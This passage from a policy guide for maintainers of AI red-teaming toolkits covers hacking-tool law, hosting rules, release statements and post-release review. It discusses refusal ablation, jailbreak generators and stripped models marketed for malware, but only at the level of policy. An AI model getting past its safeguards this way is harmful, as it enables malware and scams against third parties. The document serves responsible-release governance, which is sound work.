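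The team expects to reconsider the trained attacker soonest. If general-purpose models reach a 4% success rate per attempt, their chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts rises to 56%, and releasing the attacker would add about 80 successful misusers per 1,000. At a 5% success rate, releasing it would add none, and the team could publish the attacker and close the server.

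## Publishing the tool: law, hosting rules, release statements and later review

Computer-crime law in several countries covers people who supply hacking tools as well as people who use them, so maintainers need to know whether they can legally publish what they have chosen to release. Whether supplying a tool is a crime usually depends on what the supplier intended or believed.

### Intent in British and German law

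In the UK, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act covers "articles", which can be programs or data, for use in computer crime. Under the official text, *Computer misuse offences*, it is an offence to make, adapt or supply an article intending that someone will use it to break into a computer or disrupt one. It is also an offence to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" in this way, even if the supplier doesn't want that to happen. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

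Someone who publishes a toolkit for researchers faces little risk under the first offence, but the second could be a problem. *Hacking tool guidance finally appears*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, reports that the Home Office suggested a 50% test for "likely" while the law was going through Parliament. It isn't clear what the 50% would apply to. Suppose 1,000 people download a tool and each has a 1% chance of using it in a crime. Any one of them is very unlikely to misuse it, but the chance that at least one will is above 99.9%. The maintainer is therefore much safer if the "article" is a single copy than if it is the program as a whole.

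Prosecutors' guidance from the time helps a little. The Computer Crime Research Center reported in January 2008 that, under the guidance, prosecutors were to consider what a tool does, who its creator expected to use it, whether it had a legitimate purpose and whether many people had installed it. They were also to consider whether the creator gave it to a "closed and vetted list of IT security professionals" or posted it openly. Possessing a tool was not enough on its own. Vetted access would therefore count in a maintainer's favour, but the maintainer of a new toolkit could not cite a large user base. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) also reminds prosecutors that some programs have both legitimate and criminal uses.

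Section 202c of the German criminal code, as reproduced in LexMea's *Strafgesetzbuch*, punishes people who prepare to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit such a crime. The maximum sentence is now two years in prison. It was one year in 2009, when the Federal Constitutional Court considered three complaints against the section.

One complainant, a computer science professor in Berlin, was in much the same position as a toolkit maintainer. He put security-analysis tools on his website for his students, where strangers could download them too, and he knew that a few students had misused them. In *Strafbarkeit des Vorbereitens des Ausspähens und Abfangens von Daten* (2009), the Bundesverfassungsgericht declined to take up the complaints because none of the three complainants was at risk of prosecution. It held that section 202c covers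 only programs developed or modified with the intention of using them for these crimes, not programs that are merely suitable, or even especially suitable, for crime. The intention must also be visible from outside, for example in the program's design or in marketing clearly aimed at illegal use.

A second requirement for guilt is that the person must at least expect someone to use the program for a crime, and accept that outcome. This protected another complainant, the managing director of a security company whose staff obtained real malware from dubious internet forums to test clients' systems. The company tested systems only with their owners' permission, so the director was not preparing a crime.

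A dual-use tool is therefore outside the German offence even if its publisher believes some users will misuse it. In the UK, supplying the same tool can be an offence if the publisher believes misuse is likely. The professor's knowledge of his students' misuse did not make him liable in Germany, but a British prosecutor could have used it as evidence of what he thought likely.

The German section implements a 2001 Council of Europe convention on cybercrime, which covers programs designed or adapted primarily for these crimes and exempts authorised testing. But the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, concluded in *Die Strafbarkeit des „Hackings“* (2024) that courts still find it hard to distinguish dual-use tools from malware, and that security professionals will probably remain unsure of their legal position. It also describes French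 law, which accepts research and computer security as legitimate reasons for handling such programs. According to heise online's *Hacker Paragraph*, Germany's governing parties promised "legal certainty for IT security research" in their coalition agreement. In August 2026, Germany's computer science society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), was still objecting that the law prevents outsiders from responsibly reporting flaws.

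These British and German offences concern attacks on computers and data, so they apply more clearly to some of the three toolkit functions than to others. Someone who strips the refusals from a model on their own machine has not broken into anything, so the maintainer's risk comes from what the altered model might do next, such as write malware. A jailbreak generator is closer to a traditional hacking tool if it can make an AI agent hand over another person's data. It is less clear that using one's own account to get a forbidden answer counts as breaking into a computer. Neither offence covers a tool just because it gets a model to explain how to make a poison.

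### AI rules for model developers

Newer rules on AI mostly apply to the people who develop models. The EU AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the models' providers, who can voluntarily use its code of practice to show that they comply. Neither the Act nor the code imposes a duty on someone just for publishing an interpretability or red-teaming toolkit. The Act requires suppliers of tools for high-risk AI systems to agree in writing what information and help they will give the system's provider, but Article 25 exempts tools published under a free and open-source licence.

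A maintainer could take on legal duties by shipping a model with the toolkit, such as a trained attacker large and general enough to count as a general-purpose model. Altering someone else's model is less likely to create such duties. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a person who modifies a general-purpose model as a new provider if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Refusal ablation takes a tiny fraction of that, so even people who publish models with refusals removed usually fall well below the threshold.

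The US executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), places no duty on toolkit publishers either. The president tells agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers of models with advanced cyber abilities could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order rules out using this framework as authority for compulsory licensing of new models. The president also tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers. Toolkit publishers are still subject to ordinary laws against knowingly helping someone commit a crime.

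### What GitHub and Hugging Face allow

Websites that host code and models have their own rules, which affect most maintainers sooner than the law does. GitHub hosts the code for Heretic, the free ablation tool that the FT tested. A May 2026 alert about that test from the law firm Akerman quotes GitHub as saying it allows code that people could misuse because the code has "educational value and provides a net benefit to the security community." GitHub's rules, as revised in 2021, forbid using the site to directly support unlawful attacks and let GitHub restrict dual-use code in rare cases of widespread abuse.

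GitHub's policy suits software flaws better than one-click ablation, which no patch can undo. GitHub justifies the policy by its benefit to security research as a whole. It doesn't require anyone to estimate what a particular function adds, so a maintainer can't treat GitHub's permission as a risk assessment.

Hugging Face's content policy depends more on a model's purpose. According to Stokel-Walker, it prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals can do some of these things even if nobody designed it to.

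In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive cyber use. A month later, Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had another stripped version of GLM-5.3 on the site, whose name didn't mention offensive cyber use. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and the uploader claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Models that other people openly marketed for cyberattacks were also still available. The makers of one claimed it had produced working ransomware in tests.

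Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it removed one model and left the others. If the name was the reason, uploaders can get around the rule by choosing a different name. But some openly marketed models stayed up, which suggests that Hugging Face doesn't apply the rule consistently even to people who announce their purpose. Enforcement may depend partly on complaints. In an earlier case, reported in Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company removed only some of the models that journalists had pointed out.

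Replacing the rule with a test of model behaviour would be hard. If one person removes a model's refusals because it kept refusing innocent questions, and another does so to write ransomware, the two resulting models may behave identically. A host that judged only by behaviour would have to ban both or allow both. It could more easily identify models that someone had trained further on attack code, because that training is evidence of purpose whatever the model is called.

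The German court also counted marketing as evidence of a program's purpose, but it could consider the design too. Maintainers should therefore describe a toolkit accurately and avoid advertising its worst uses. A harmless-sounding description won't help much if the toolkit's main button produces a ready-to-use model with refusals removed.

### What to put in a release statement

In a release statement, the maintainer explains what a toolkit can do, what they left out and why. Many researchers already do something similar when they submit a paper to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They state on its checklist whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of "data or models that have a high risk for misuse." The checklist gives language models, image generators and datasets collected from the internet as examples.

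Several 2026 papers on steering answered "not applicable" to the checklist's question about data and models, one of them because it released only steering code. That is a fair answer to the question as worded, since steering code is neither, but the code may be all someone needs to change a model they can already download. The question works for a laboratory that releases a new model, because the risk comes from the released file itself. It doesn't cover the risk of a toolkit, which comes from combining it with other people's files.

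The checklist also has a broader question about a paper's possible harm to society. Authors could discuss a tool there, but they wouldn't have to describe the safeguards on a particular release. Adding "code" to the safeguards question would fix this, although researchers releasing ordinary training scripts would then have to answer it too. They could do so in a sentence if the question asked what the code lets people do that existing tools do not.

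*Memory Inception*, another 2026 steering paper, gives a fuller answer. It describes a limited release and recommends access control and audit logs. These measures help a company that runs the steering software on its own servers and wants to know which employee changed a model's behaviour. They would do little about someone who runs the code at home, because that person controls the logs. A release statement should therefore specify where each safeguard works.

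The next table shows what the invented university team from the worked decision might write, compared with the vague wording that maintainers often use.

| Subject | Too vague to check | What the team might write |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | "We have restricted some functions." | "The toolkit measures compliance after refusal ablation and then discards the altered model. It cannot save one." |
| Misuse considered | "People could misuse this tool." | "People who can't program could use a saved model to write scam messages or malware." |
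| Existing tools | "Similar tools are available." | "In our test, 18 of 60 novices succeeded with the full function and 17 of 60 with the best free tool. The true difference could be anything from 0 to about 180 per 1,000." |
| Safeguards | "For research use only." | "The trained attacker runs only on our server, for 10 vetted groups. We read the logs every week." |
| Unknowns | Nothing | "We can't estimate how likely a developer is to train a model against our deception probe." |
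| Review | "We will monitor the situation." | "We will review these choices in six months, or sooner if someone releases an equally good attacker. Report misuse to this address." |

Readers can check the second version and disagree with it. A reviewer might think 60 volunteers too few, or know of a better free tool. The statement also gives the maintainer a dated record of what they believed, which could matter under a law like section 3A. It can name a missing part, as the first row does, but it shouldn't explain how to restore that part or list the inputs that get past a filter.

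A release statement takes perhaps a day to write once the maintainer has made the estimates, so if it takes much longer, the estimates probably haven't been made yet.

### What to watch after release

Even a good estimate of a toolkit's risk can be wrong within months because open-weight models improve quickly. A maintainer who reviews the toolkit once a year could miss a whole generation of models. Reviewing it every six months is reasonable, with an earlier review if something important changes.

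The most important change may be the maintainer's own. An ablation function that supports only small, weak models becomes riskier when an update adds a model as capable as GLM-5.3, even if the function's code stays the same. The maintainer should treat support for a much more capable model as a new release decision. They could also disable the ablation function for that model and publish the rest of the update.

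GitHub lists a toolkit's public forks, which are copies that other people can develop separately, but not private copies. It's fairly easy to check whether a popular public fork has restored a function the maintainer left out. If one has, the maintainer should ask whether the omission still justifies the burden on researchers.

A maintainer can also search Hugging Face for altered models labelled with the toolkit's name. Uploaders often label a model with the tool or method they used, which makes it possible to count the thousands of stripped models there. If the number labelled with the toolkit's name rises, people are using the function to make models they intend to share, which a research toolkit rarely needs to support. The count doesn't measure how many people use those models for harm, and it misses models uploaded without the label.

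Reports of misuse are better evidence of harm, but investigators can seldom trace an attack to a toolkit, so a lack of reports is only slightly reassuring. One credible report that novices are using a function for serious crime would justify moving the function to a server or leaving it out of the next version. The report might also weaken the maintainer's legal position in the UK, since they would find it harder to claim afterwards that they thought such use unlikely. The maintainer should pass the report to the affected model's developer and to any site that hosts the altered model.

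New substitutes usually favour relaxing a restriction, as long as they stay available. New defences that stop the old tools favour tightening one.

### Withdrawing a tool

Substitutes can also disappear or stop improving. Heretic's GitHub repository was archived in November 2026. Archiving makes a repository read-only, but anyone can still download the code, and Heretic's open-source licence lets them continue the work in a fork. Development may therefore have continued elsewhere, and a maintainer would need to check whether any fork has added support for models released since then.

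If a successor keeps up with new models, the substitute is as good as before and the estimate of marginal risk hardly changes. If nobody updates the tool, it will still work on the models it already supports but may fail on new ones with different designs. Suppose only 10% of novices succeed with it on a new model, down from 29%, while 30% would succeed with a well-maintained one-click function. In the earlier invented example, the function would then add 200 successful misusers per 1,000 instead of 10. A maintainer who released such a function because Heretic existed would have to reconsider the decision for each new model. Defence researchers can keep using the archived version as a fixed test, although the test will become weaker as newer attacks appear.

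A maintainer who withdraws a tool can prevent some new downloads but can't remove the copies people already have. Suppose 5,000 people have downloaded it and another 100 download it each month. Withdrawal leaves the 5,000 copies in place and prevents at most 1,200 downloads over the next year, and fewer if someone puts a copy on another site. It also stops official updates, which is useful if the tool needs regular work to handle new models and nobody else takes that on. If part of the tool runs on the maintainer's server, they can switch that part off for everyone.

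Announcing a withdrawal in advance can make it even less effective. When Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitated real people, it gave uploaders a short period before it removed the models. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organised to save the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. But researchers who depend on a tool need notice so that they can finish their work or find a replacement. A maintainer can give that notice for a hosted function, because outsiders can't copy it in full, but a public warning about a downloadable function gives everybody a reason to save a copy first.
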